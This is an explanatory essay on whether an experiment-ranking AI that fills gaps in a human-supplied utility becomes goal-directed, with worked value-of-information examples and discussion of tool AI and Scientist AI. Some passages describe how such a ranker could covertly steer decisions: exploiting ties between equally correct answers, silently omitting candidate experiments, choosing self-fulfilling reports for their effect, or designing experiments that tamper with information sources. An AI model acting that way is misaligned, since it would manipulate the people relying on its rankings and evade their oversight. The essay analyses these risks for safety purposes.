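# Whether filling gaps in a human-supplied utility makes an experiment-ranking AI goal-directed

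## Experiment ranking and the claim that a ranking system is only a tool

Experiment ranking means ordering possible experiments by how much good each would do, minus its cost. Researchers do this informally when they decide what to run next. An AI system can do it explicitly by estimating what each experiment would probably reveal, working out how the result would change a later decision, and scoring that change with a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Someone has to supply that rule, but hardly anyone can write down everything they care about. When the system fills in the missing parts, some people who study AI safety see it as ordinary understanding of a request, while others suspect that a program that decides what its user values has acquired aims of its own.

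AI systems that propose experiments already exist. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) reports that several have produced findings that laboratories later confirmed, and describes a workflow in which scientists choose which experiments to pursue. Zitnik notes that in mathematics a computer can often check a candidate solution with almost no effort, so a system can generate huge numbers of them and keep the good ones. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and it settles only part of the question, so a laboratory that cannot run every proposed experiment needs a way to decide which to run first.

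### A laboratory with two experiments

Suppose a laboratory has a new compound that might work as a drug, and two experiments could help it find out. A cell assay, which exposes cells in a dish to the compound, is cheap but often misleading. An animal study is more reliable but costs more. The head of the laboratory asks an AI system which experiment to run, and tells it what a working drug would be worth, what the laboratory would lose by developing one that doesn't work, and how much money each experiment would cost.

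The head of the laboratory has said nothing about the animals. They may have forgotten, or thought the matter too obvious to mention. They may also never have decided how much harm to animals a more reliable answer would justify, in which case they could not have written it down.

The system in this story is an *experiment ranker*, an AI that orders candidate experiments by expected value and reports the order to people, who choose and carry out the experiments. The *principal* is the person or group whose purposes the ranking should serve, here the head of the laboratory. The *stated utility* is the function the principal supplied, which includes outcomes, costs, constraints and their weights. This function can be precise and still leave things out.

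A *gap* is anything the ranking depends on that the stated utility does not settle. It can be a missing term, such as the animals, an ambiguous term (does a drug "work" if it shrinks tumours but patients live no longer?), or an unstated trade-off, such as how much money a month's delay is worth. *Gap-filling* is any procedure that supplies a value for a gap so that the ranker can compute a ranking. This definition is deliberately wide. It includes asking the principal about animals, guessing from what other laboratories do, and giving animals a weight of zero because the programmer never thought about them.

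### Tools and agents

The best-known case for treating such systems as harmless tools is Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote it in 2012 to explain why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He objected, among other things, that the institute seemed to assume a powerful AI would act on the world in pursuit of a goal. He pointed out that most software does not do this. Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and leaves the driving to the user, who can change a setting to get a different route.

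He defines a tool as a program that takes two steps. It must first "Calculate which action A would maximize parameter P, based on existing data set D." It must then summarize the calculation in a form people can use, stating what A is, what A would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also score well on P. An agent performs the same calculation and then executes A.

Both versions do the same calculation, so on this definition a tool can be exactly as clever as an agent. They differ in what happens to the answer. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, and that wherever this is possible, they can have the program summarize the answer instead of acting on it. He argued that neither step of the tool version instructs the program to maximize anything in the world, so describing it as "wanting" something is "a category error".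 He granted that a tool might misinterpret a question, score the options badly and put the wrong one first, but he saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone about its results.

Karnofsky described a tool that treats its data set as fixed and, if more data would help, reports what to collect and why. An experiment ranker does nearly the same thing. His description answers a possible objection that experiments are an awkward case because gathering new data is itself a way of acting on the world. He also expected people to hand over more of the data collection in time, dropping particular steps of human review once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended.

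### The program Karnofsky wrote down

The 2012 definition starts with the parameter P already in hand. An earlier version shows where P comes from. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) is a record of a telephone call and the emails that followed it, between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. On 15 May Tallinn warned that someone using a powerful question-answering system could cause a disaster through a bug, or through ambiguity in the questions they put to it. Karnofsky replied that this worry suits an AI built to bring about an outcome, whereas his would only report. Tallinn doubted that anyone could draw the line so easily, and on 18 May Karnofsky sent him a sketch of the program. Slightly simplified, and in plainer notation, it runs:

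```
U = build_utility(what the user typed)
for each action on the list:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = U(outcome)
    if score beats the best so far: keep this score and this action
report(the action kept)
```

The program's first line turns the user's words into a scoring rule. Karnofsky glossed it as "a human-quality function for understanding what the speaker wants", and he plainly thought it the easy part. In the laboratory, this function must turn some sentences about money into a rule that can score every outcome the program will meet, including outcomes in which animals have died. A human assistant with the same instructions would probably not disregard the animals' deaths. They would assume that the head of the laboratory minded at least somewhat, or they would go back and ask. A function as good as a human at understanding the speaker would do the same. Gap-filling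 was therefore part of tool AI from the start.

The next step is to loop over the possible actions. Karnofsky treated the list of actions as fixed, and the laboratory has three: run the cell assay, run the animal study, or run neither.

The prediction function takes an action and the data and returns what would happen. Karnofsky thought this was the only component that had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. Nobody knows an experiment's result in advance, so an experiment ranker needs slightly more from the function than the sketch provides: a probability for each possible result, and what the laboratory would do after seeing it.

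The filled gap affects the ranking at the scoring line, which applies the utility function to the predicted outcome. If the constructed function gives animals a weight of zero, the animal study's score is not reduced for the animals it uses. With a large enough weight, the study falls below the cell assay in the ranking, even though the data and predictions are the same.

The comparison keeps only the action with the highest score so far. A ranker would keep all the scores and sort them, and the 2012 definition does require the runners-up. Either way, each action needs a numerical score to be compared. The sketch has no way to return a conditional answer, such as "it depends how much you mind about the animals", though a designer could add one.

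The program's last line reports the recommended action. Karnofsky imagined an interface like Google Maps that would break the action into parts and show predictions for different times and under different assumptions. Replacing this line with an instruction to carry out the action would make the program an agent by his own definition. Tallinn asked whether it would be rather trivial to add a main loop that used the predictor to maximize some explicit utility function. "Probably though not definitely," Karnofsky answered, but he thought people would have good reason not to do it.

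Karnofsky asked Tallinn which of the functions worried him, and Tallinn named the prediction function. Neither man singled out the line that builds the utility, and by 2012 it had been reduced to the letter P. The later post even describes a tool as having no driving utility function of any kind, which seems to conflict with the utility function in the program's first line. The two are consistent if a "driving" function is one that makes the program act. The function in the sketch scores options, and no line of the program acts on the world to raise the score. That distinction is fair, but it leaves open who decided what the function contains.

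Karnofsky proposed letting users correct the program when it misreads them. A user who dislikes the answer adds a constraint or changes the request, and the program calculates again. In *Tools versus agents*, a reply to the 2012 post, Stuart Armstrong agreed that a few rounds of this might bring the system closer to what people mean, as long as they understand their options, but he doubted that they would. The best plan for a complicated goal may be a long series of small technical steps. People would then depend on the program's summary to know what they were choosing, and Armstrong called the ability to summarize well "nearly the entirety of the problem".

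In the laboratory example, a principal who sees an animal study at the top of the list will probably notice what they forgot to mention, because the study has the word "animal" in its name. The list would not have given them this hint if the unmentioned drawback had been a solvent that is dangerous to dispose of.

### Scientist AI

Karnofsky later put less weight on the distinction between tools and agents. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had once thought it a strong candidate for the reason experts seemed unworried by the risks of advanced AI, but that he no longer believed they had such a reason. His longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, might make agents much easier to build than tools, and that deep learning makes it very hard to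 see how a system reaches its answers. He did not rule out the tool approach, but he thought it more likely to prove infeasible than he had supposed.

The leading current attempt to show that it is feasible is Scientist AI, a project of Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at the research organisation LawZero. In September LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars for its work. The system's central component, the Predictor, takes a question and a context and returns a probability. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training it so that the effects of its answers on the world never serve as a training signal, and therefore never reward it for steering events. Around the Predictor sits a *scaffold*, explicit code that determines which questions to ask it and what to do with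 the answers, including whether to withhold one that looks likely to cause harm. In the design described in *AI Safety* (2026), when the whole system has a goal to pursue, the scaffold receives the goal and does the planning. For scientific work, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the system suggest experiments likely to reduce uncertainty between competing theories, and that humans perform them. The system has no drive of its own to run any. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) explains that if two theories fit the past data equally well, the system averages across both without trying to settle which is right.

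That description doesn't mention money or animals, and a Predictor doesn't need information about either. It can estimate how often the cell assay would mislead without any information about the consequences of a misleading result. But to rank the two experiments by their value to the laboratory, somebody must supply a utility function, and in this design the natural place for it is the scaffold. The first line of Karnofsky's program has therefore moved to the scaffold, where it serves the same purpose as before.

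Scientist AI also has to interpret incomplete instructions when it checks actions proposed by other AI systems, which is another of its intended uses. Bengio and colleagues propose that it consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule and estimate the chance that an action breaks at least one of them. This is a cautious way to treat an ambiguous rule, but it still requires judging which interpretations are plausible. The formal guarantees in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper cover only the Predictor, not the safety of agentic scaffolds built on top of it.

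### Three questions about gap-filling

People who argue over whether gap-filling is harmless are often arguing about different things. It helps to take the dispute as three questions, in this order:

1. Is gap-filling value learning?
2. Does gap-filling make the ranker goal-directed?
3. Does gap-filling undermine the safety claims that people make for tools?

*Value learning* means inferring what a person wants from evidence such as instructions, choices or answers. A ranker seems to do this when it queries the head of the laboratory about animals and uses the reply. A ranker with a built-in weight of zero for animals fills the same gap without using evidence about anyone. If the head of the laboratory has never made up their mind about animals, it is unclear what a ranker could infer.

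A system is *goal-directed* if it produces outputs because they favour some outcomes in the world over others. The ranker seems close to meeting this definition, since it puts one experiment at the top because the predicted outcomes score higher. Karnofsky would reply that showing a high score on a screen differs from trying to bring the outcome about. Whether the ranker qualifies depends largely on what "because" means, and the formal definitions differ. The source of the scores may also matter, since a ranker that invents a weight for animals has contributed something that a ranker with a complete utility function has not.

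The safety claims are that people still make the decision, that they can inspect the reasoning and ask again, and that the program has no motive to deceive them. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute disputed Karnofsky's case soon after it appeared, and gap-filling is another reason to check each claim separately. Deciding whether the program has goals would not settle all three. If the ranker fills a gap wrongly and nobody notices, the laboratory may run an experiment that its head would have refused, even if the program has no goals.

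## Ranking experiments under a complete human utility

When the stated utility has no gaps, ranking experiments takes only arithmetic. Suppose the head of the laboratory has reduced everything they care about, including animals, to a few numbers. Developing the compound gains 100 points if it works and loses 60 if it doesn't, and dropping it scores 0. Running the cell assay subtracts 5 points and the animal study 15, counting money, delay and staff time. The compound has a 0.4 probability of working.

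### The value of information

An experiment helps the laboratory only if some result would change what it does next. The *value of information* is the rise in expected utility from seeing the result before making the decision. For an experiment e, the ranker calculates:

```
VOI(e) = [ sum over results r of  P(r | e) × max EU(d | r) ]  −  max EU(d)
```

Here d is a decision, either "develop" or "drop", and EU(d) is its expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The last term, max EU(d), is the expected utility of the better decision if the laboratory decides today. EU(d | r) is the same sum, using the probabilities the laboratory would hold after seeing result r. The maximum is inside the brackets because the laboratory can make a different decision after each result. P(r | e) is the probability that experiment e gives result r. The ranker then subtracts each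 experiment's cost and sorts the experiments by what remains.

Before costs, the value of information is never negative, because the laboratory can always ignore the result. *Sequential Decisions* gives a stronger version as a basic theorem of expected utility theory: if an experiment is free and might change the decision, waiting for the result is strictly better than deciding now.

The formula comes from decision analysis. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (2000; first published in 1961) developed techniques for applying utility and subjective probability to ordinary sampling problems. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), the engineer Ronald Howard argued that a measure built from probabilities alone could not show how much an uncertainty matters to a decision-maker. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022) applied the method to chemical toxicity tests in *A value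 of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*. Like the experiments in the laboratory example, these tests differ in cost, duration and reliability.

### Working through the two experiments

If the laboratory decides today, developing the compound is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 60 = 4 points. Dropping it is worth 0, so the laboratory would develop it. The decision is close, since developing breaks even when the probability of success is 0.375.

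The cell assay has a sensitivity of 0.8, which means that a working compound tests positive 80% of the time. Its specificity is 0.7, so a compound that doesn't work tests negative 70% of the time and gives a false positive the other 30%. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The compound works and tests positive with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. It doesn't work but tests positive anyway with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. A positive result therefore has probability 0.50.
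2. After a positive result, the probability that the compound works is 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64. Developing it is then worth 0.64 × 100 − 0.36 × 60 = 42.4 points.
3. After a negative result, the probability that it works is 0.08 / 0.50 = 0.16. Developing it would lose 34.4 points on average, so the laboratory drops it and scores 0.
4. The average over both results is 0.50 × 42.4 + 0.50 × 0 = 21.2. Subtracting the 4 points for deciding today leaves a value of information of 17.2, and subtracting the cost of 5 leaves 12.2.

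The animal study has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.9. The same steps give:

| | Cell assay | Animal study |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a positive result | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Probability that the compound works, after a positive | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Probability that the compound works, after a negative | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Value of developing after a positive | 42.4 | 78.2 |
| Value of developing after a negative | −34.4 | −54.3 |
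| Expected utility if the laboratory sees the result first | 21.2 | 34.4 |
| Value of information | 17.2 | 30.4 |
| Cost | 5 | 15 |
| Net value | 12.2 | 15.4 |

The animal study ranks first, the cell assay second, and running neither last, with a net value of 0. A perfect test would have a value of information of 36, because the laboratory would develop the compound only when it worked and would average 40 points instead of 4. The animal study provides most of that value.

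The laboratory could also run both experiments. If the two tests' errors are independent, the animal study would add about 16.2 points after a positive cell assay and cost 15, which makes it barely worthwhile. It would not be worth running after a negative assay. Running the assay first, and the animal study only after a positive result, has a net value of 12.8, still below 15.4. Running the assay after the animal study would waste money, since no assay result could change the decision based on the study.

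### Information gain

An older measure leaves out the decision altogether. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, borrowed Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, entropy, to compare experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world." The *information gain* is the expected fall in entropy:

```
IG(e) = H(p) − [ sum over results r of  P(r | e) × H(p after r) ]
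H(p)  = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)
```

In the example, p is the probability that the compound works. Entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 bits when p is 0 or 1. The laboratory starts with 0.97 bits of uncertainty. It can expect to have 0.79 bits left after the cell assay and 0.38 after the animal study, so the expected information gains are about 0.18 and 0.59 bits.

The animal study ranks first on both measures here, but only because of the particular numbers. Suppose a failed development would lose 10 points instead of 60. The laboratory should then develop the compound even after a negative cell assay, because a 16% chance of success is high enough to justify it. The assay can't change the decision, so its value of information is 0. The animal study could change it, but its value of information is 3.4 points and it costs 15, so the laboratory should run neither experiment and go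 straight to development. The information gains are still 0.18 bits for the assay and 0.59 bits for the animal study, because the formula doesn't include payoffs or costs.

*A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* compares five hypothetical toxicity tests by their cost per correct regulatory decision. Reducing a test's cost or duration by a factor of five could affect the choice of test more than reducing its uncertainty by the same factor, although uncertainty mattered about as much when the decision was more complicated.

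Researchers have tried to include cost directly in measures of information gain. *Designing Informative Actions* (2026), which scores experiments designed by AI research agents, divides the gain by the cost and gives a score of zero to any design that exceeds the budget. By this measure the animal study leads narrowly, with 0.040 bits per point against 0.036. Dividing by cost makes sense when spreading a budget over many experiments, but it can mislead when choosing only one. For example, dividing the value of information by cost would put the cell assay first, even though the animal study leaves the laboratory 3.2 points better off.

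The alternative is to subtract costs from the information gain, as *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* suggests and *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) does in one of its reward formulas. This requires a rate for converting bits into points. In the laboratory, dividing each experiment's value of information by its information gain gives about 94 points per bit for the cell assay and 51 for the animal study, so no single rate is right for both.

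Information gain has a utility function built in, so it isn't a neutral way to rank experiments, even though nobody has to supply that function. Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth (2026) show in *ACTION-BED* that maximizing information gain is equivalent to minimizing the loss of a forecaster who announces probabilities and whose penalty grows as the probability they gave to the truth shrinks. This utility function rewards accurate forecasts, whereas the laboratory wants to know whether to develop a drug.

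### How Scientist AI would generate experiments

In their 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues chose information gain for the experiment generator. Information gain here means the reduction in uncertainty about which theory is true. Each experiment's results would be added to the data before the next round of experiments is proposed.

There are far too many possible experiments to score one by one, so Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the gain from a description of the experiment. To make a training example, the system takes a candidate experiment, draws a theory according to its probability, and draws a result as if that theory were true. It then divides the result's probability under that theory by its overall probability and takes the logarithm. In the laboratory, a working compound has a 0.95 probability of testing positive in the animal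 study, against 0.44 overall, so a true positive scores about 1.1 bits. A false positive scores about −2.1 bits because it is evidence against the theory that was drawn. The average over all combinations of theory and result, weighted by their probabilities, is the 0.59 bits calculated above.

The estimator then helps train the generator, using a technique called a GFlowNet. The trained generator samples experiments at random, with a higher probability for those expected to yield more information. If it sampled in exact proportion to information gain and chose only between the laboratory's two experiments, it would propose the animal study about three times in four.

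Scientist AI would also act as a guardrail. Before people see a proposed experiment, it would estimate the probability that the experiment is harmful and reject it if the risk is too high. Bengio and colleagues foresee a subtler danger, that a system could design experiments that tamper with the source of the information. For example, an instrument rigged to always give decisive readings might look very informative. They propose excluding such tampering from the permitted experiments and treating the AI's own computations as outside the world it reasons about.

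Scientist AI would select experiments and leave people to carry them out. This is a deliberate choice, since machines have been able to do both for years. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam, a robot that selected yeast experiments to distinguish between hypotheses and then carried them out.

### What is left for the ranker to choose

With a complete utility, the ranker has almost nothing to decide, because the probabilities, the utility function and the list of experiments together determine every net value, and the net values determine the order. Two programmers working separately would both get 12.2 and 15.4 from the laboratory's numbers. The choice of unit doesn't affect the order either, since doubling every payoff and every cost doubles both net values. If a ranker puts the cell assay first, it has made a mistake or used different numbers, and checking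 the calculation will show which.

This matters for safety because a ranker with a hidden preference for cell assays could not act on it without giving a wrong answer. Bengio and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about probabilities. They insist that each question should have only one valid answer, because a hidden agent could use a choice between equally correct answers to influence events. Having only one correct answer doesn't show that the ranker has no goal, since a perfect chess program may also have only one best move.

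Ties are an exception. If the animal study cost 18.2 points, both experiments would have a net value of 12.2 and either order would be correct. The programmer can settle ties beforehand with a rule such as "put the cheaper experiment first".

A harder exception arises when the ranking affects the facts it depends on. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an AI how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will also see the answer, so a forecast of either 0.1 or 0.9 might come true because they saw it. An AI that picks one of them is making a decision about the founder's future that she didn't ask it to make.

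The same thing could happen in the laboratory. Suppose its most careful technicians always work on the experiment that ranks first, and that without them the animal study's specificity drops from 0.9 to 0.8, while the cell assay is equally reliable with anyone. If the ranker puts the animal study first, the study's net value is 15.4, above the assay's 12.2, so the ranking is correct. If the ranker puts the assay first, the study's net value falls to 11.8, below the assay's, so that ranking is correct too. The laboratory's utility function could decide between the two rankings, since the first leaves the laboratory better off. But the program would then be choosing its report for the effect the report has, which a tool is not supposed to do.

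Heitzig's solution for forecasts is to report a set of probabilities chosen by a rule fixed in advance, so that the AI has no discretion. Bengio and colleagues (2026) leave the choice between self-fulfilling predictions to the scaffold, which must use explicit criteria that people have audited.

### Approximation, candidates and priors

The claim that nothing is left to choose applies to the exact ranking, which nobody can compute for most real problems. The laboratory has two hypotheses and two possible results per experiment, so the calculation fits in a table. A realistic model may have thousands of unknown quantities and a continuous range of results. The program must update all its probabilities and find the best decision for each possible result, then average over the results. Rossa and colleagues call the usual information-gain version of this problem "doubly intractable", because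 it nests one difficult calculation inside another. They make it easier by training one network to choose experiments and another to choose the decisions that follow, but the answer is still approximate.

The laboratory's two net values are only 3.2 points apart, so errors of two points in opposite directions could reverse their order. Two honest rankers using different shortcuts could therefore disagree, and it would be hard to tell a shortcut that happens to favour cell assays from a preference for them. Planning a series of experiments is harder still, because twenty experiments can run in more than two billion billion orders, even before counting plans that change after a surprising result.

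The formula also assumes that whoever sees the result will make the best decision. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, study what happens when someone else decides by a fixed rule, as a regulator might. Suppose the company's board refuses to develop any compound with less than a 95% chance of working. A positive animal study raises the chance only to 86%, and positive results from both experiments raise it only to 94% if their errors are independent. No result would change the board's decision, so the laboratory would do best to run neither experiment. Iqbal and Rainforth prove that under some rules, more informative data can make the expected outcome worse. A ranker therefore has to predict how people will respond to a result, and a complete utility function doesn't contain that prediction.

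Someone must also list the experiments to be ranked. Suppose a test on laboratory-grown human tissue had a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.85 and a cost of 8. Its net value would be 18.6, higher than that of either other experiment. If nobody thought of it, the animal study would stay at the top, and every number in the ranking would still be correct. When people write the list, they are responsible for the omission, but a system that generates its own candidates could influence the laboratory by leaving one out, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal that it had done so.

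The ranker also takes the probabilities as given. The 0.4 is a prior, which someone assigned before seeing any results. In this example, the animal study stays first for any prior between about 0.21 and 0.66. Outside that range, neither experiment alone is worth its cost. The order is much more sensitive to the animal study's specificity, and the cell assay moves ahead if that falls below about 0.81.

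Statisticians have methods for designers who don't fully trust their model. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the probabilities in the expected-utility formula with a more general weighting of the possible results. This may protect the laboratory from an overconfident model, but somebody has to choose the weighting. Someone who wanted a particular experiment to rank first could also choose the prior to favour it, and a correct calculation would then put it first. The safety argument in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues excludes this by assuming that the prior and the data serve only to find out what is true.

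## Finding what the stated utility leaves open

The animal study's lead over the cell assay, 15.4 points to 12.2, is reliable only if the head of the laboratory has counted everything they care about. If they left out the 40 animals the study would use, the ranker will still report the same two numbers, because leaving a term out is arithmetically the same as giving it a weight of zero.

### One cost term or eight

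The standard formula for choosing experiments makes this omission easy. King gives it as a recurrence, for a laboratory that wants to find out as cheaply as possible which of several hypotheses is true:

```
V(H) = min over experiments e of
       [ c(e) + sum over outcomes o of  P(o | e, H) × V(H after o) ]
```

H is the set of hypotheses with their current probabilities, and V(H) is the expected cost of telling them apart. For each experiment, the formula adds the direct cost, c(e), to the expected cost of the work that would remain after each outcome, then picks the experiment with the smallest total. V is zero once the hypotheses no longer need to be told apart, and someone has to specify when that is. The payoffs of 100 and −60 points don't appear in the formula. *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* (2024) uses a similar recurrence to choose genetic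 experiments and lets users define the cost function, so anything a user cares about has to go into that function.

King warns against putting only the price there. A realistic utility function, on King's account, should include:

- how long the experiment takes
- what else the equipment could have been doing
- how scarce the samples or reagents are
- the probability that the experiment fails
- safety and environmental risk
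- whether other experiments can run in parallel
- the value of confirming an important result quickly
- the expected scientific importance of the knowledge

The list doesn't mention animals. King says elsewhere in the review that scientists should be able to obtain their observations ethically, so the omission is probably not due to indifference. Even a specialist setting out what a realistic utility needs can leave out something that matters. The list also gives no weights for its terms, and a ranker can't combine a reagent's scarcity with a safety risk until someone specifies how much each counts.

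### Four kinds of gap

The animals are a *missing term*. People often leave out things they care about when they list their objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students, who had all recently chosen a business school, to imagine making that choice and write down every objective that mattered. The students then ticked the relevant objectives on a prepared list of 28 and marked the ones they had already written down. The 62 who completed the exercise correctly ticked 13.6 objectives on average but had thought of only 6.0 of these themselves. 71% had missed at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest, and 10% had missed the most important one. These high rankings are hard to explain by students ticking things that merely sounded sensible, though the prepared list may have tempted them to do that. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving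 the generation of decision objectives*, found that people listed more objectives, of the same quality, when they saw category names or when someone challenged them to do better and warned that important objectives were missing.

The word "works" is ambiguous, since a drug can shrink tumours without helping patients live longer. Tumour shrinkage is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the result people care about, and King says using one requires explicit justification. Laboratory instructions are often just as unclear. King quotes a yeast protocol with the instruction to incubate the cells "overnight", which might mean 12 hours or 24.

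The weight given to a month's delay is an *unstated trade-off*. If the head of the laboratory never set it, the programmer who calculated the study's 15-point deduction did. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes the same practice in self-driving cars. The planning software adds up safety, comfort, progress and energy use, with weights that engineers set by running test scenarios. Wang notes that no one claims these weights are a defensible ethical judgement.

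Finally, an *unforeseen outcome* has no assigned value because nobody imagined it. King reports that when the robot Eve helped to retest published claims about cancer biology, the experiments also produced two findings by luck. If the laboratory's animal study showed that the compound did nothing to tumours but cleared up a skin infection in the mice, the stated utility would score the compound as a failed drug.

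A term that used to be clear can also become ambiguous when circumstances change. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) imagines an AI trained to be transparent when that meant explaining its reasoning clearly. Later the system becomes able to give clear explanations that don't match its reasoning, and the original instruction doesn't settle which kind of transparency people wanted. Spizzirri thinks a fixed specification becomes dangerous in highly capable autonomous systems but is often adequate for limited tools that people monitor, as most experiment rankers are.

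### The threshold weight

Every stated utility has gaps, and most of them won't change the ranking. To find out whether the animals could, give each one a weight of w points. The study uses 40 animals, so its net value becomes 15.4 − 40w, while the assay's stays at 12.2. The two are equal when:

```
15.4 − 40w = 12.2
         w = 3.2 / 40 = 0.08
```

This is the *threshold weight*, the weight on an unstated term at which the top-ranked experiment changes. The animal study ranks first below 0.08, and the cell assay ranks first above it. A working drug is worth 100 points, so someone with a weight of exactly 0.08 would give up a working drug to spare 1,250 animals. The head of the laboratory only needs to know whether their weight is above or below 0.08. Running the assay first, and the animal study only if the result is positive, would use 20 animals on average, but this plan doesn't rank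 first at any weight.

If all the plausible values lie on one side of the threshold, the laboratory can leave the gap unfilled. If the study used two animals instead of 40, the threshold would be 1.6 points per animal, which equates about 62 animals with one working drug. Few people who run animal studies would set the weight that high. Some gaps have no threshold. For example, if the assay uses more disposable plastic than the study, any penalty for plastic would put the assay further behind.

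King recommends a similar check for scientific models, called sensitivity analysis, which varies the uncertain assumptions to see which ones the conclusion depends on. The same method works for the delay penalty. Suppose the study takes four months longer than the assay, and the programmer subtracted one point per month. At m points per month, the study's lead is 3.2 − 4(m − 1), which reaches zero when m is 1.8.

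If a term is ambiguous, the ranker can rank the experiments under each reading. Suppose that only half of the compounds that shrink tumours also lengthen life, and that no other compounds do. If "works" means lengthening life, the compound's chance of working falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and a laboratory deciding today would drop it. The assay and the animal study still detect only shrinkage. A positive assay would no longer justify development, so the assay's value of information is zero. The animal study's value of information is 4 points, far less than its cost of 15, so the laboratory should run neither. The animal study still ranks first only if more than about 68% of the compounds that shrink tumours also lengthen life.

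Checking gaps one at a time can miss combinations that change the ranking. An animal weight of 0.05 and a delay penalty of 1.5 points per month are both below their thresholds. But each takes 2 points off the study's lead of 3.2, so together they put the assay ahead by 0.8. A careful ranker would therefore also test combinations of plausible values.

Someone also has to decide which weights are plausible. A programmer who assumes that nobody would weight a mouse above 0.08 has already filled part of the gap. Outcomes nobody has foreseen have no range to test, so the ranker can only report how large a surprise would have to be to affect the ranking. For example, a 1% chance that the study causes a loss of 320 points would eliminate its lead.

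### Undisclosed and unsettled preferences

When the plausible weights fall on both sides of 0.08, it matters whether the head of the laboratory already has a view. They may have turned down similar studies in the past and not thought to mention it. This is an *undisclosed preference*, a fact about what they want that the stated utility leaves out. But they may never have made up their mind, or may find that they cannot compare harm to animals with a more reliable answer. In that case the preference is *unsettled*, meaning there is no fact about what they want.

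The MBA students recognised their missing objectives as soon as they saw them, which suggests that these were mostly undisclosed. But people can recognise that something matters without having a weight for it. A laboratory head who says "of course, the animals" may have no idea whether an animal should count for 0.02 points or 0.2. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argue that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and have to construct specific preferences from more basic values. Many researchers assume instead that careful questioning uncovers opinions people already hold, an assumption that *Knowing What You Want* (2011) calls "an article of faith".

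Philosophers have a test for telling an unsettled preference from an exact tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options *incommensurable* when neither is better and they are not equally good. It gives Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

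The laboratory can run the same test. Suppose the head cannot choose between the two experiments, and a supplier then offers a discount that makes the animal study half a point cheaper. If the head had been exactly balanced, with a weight of 0.08, they would now prefer the study. If they still cannot choose, no single weight describes them, but a range might. If they find every weight from 0.05 to 0.12 reasonable, the study's net value runs from 13.4 down to 10.6, with the assay's 12.2 in between. The discount would have to exceed 1.6 points for the study to have the higher net value at every weight in that range.

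Wang suggests that an AI agent could detect hard choices in a similar way. The agent would hold several permissible sets of weights and prefer one option to another only when every set agreed. The proposal is conceptual, and Wang did not test it.

### The argument against a hidden true utility

Spizzirri argues against an assumption often made by methods for inferring what people want, that a complete utility function exists and only has to be discovered. The argument starts from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so it must rank any two outcomes or make them equal. If a person's values leave some outcomes neither ranked nor equal, no utility function can represent those values completely. More evidence would not help, because "there is no right weighting to know". *Beyond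 Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise points out that using a utility function to combine a person's value judgements assumes that their values are always commensurable.

The usual data on people's choices can't show when they are unable to compare two options. People who compare two answers to help train an AI generally have to pick one, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that they have no way to say the two are incomparable. Wang adds that a choice has several possible explanations. The record looks the same whether a laboratory head who picks the assay prefers it, picked at random because they couldn't compare the two, or began undecided and reasoned their way to a preference.

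Spizzirri's conclusion is narrower than it may seem, because a ranker only has to compare the experiments on its list. Wang points out that incommensurability is a relation between particular options, and that a choice can be easy even when it involves two very different values. Animal welfare and medical knowledge may have no common measure, yet the head of the laboratory might readily approve a study that used one mouse and settled the whole question.

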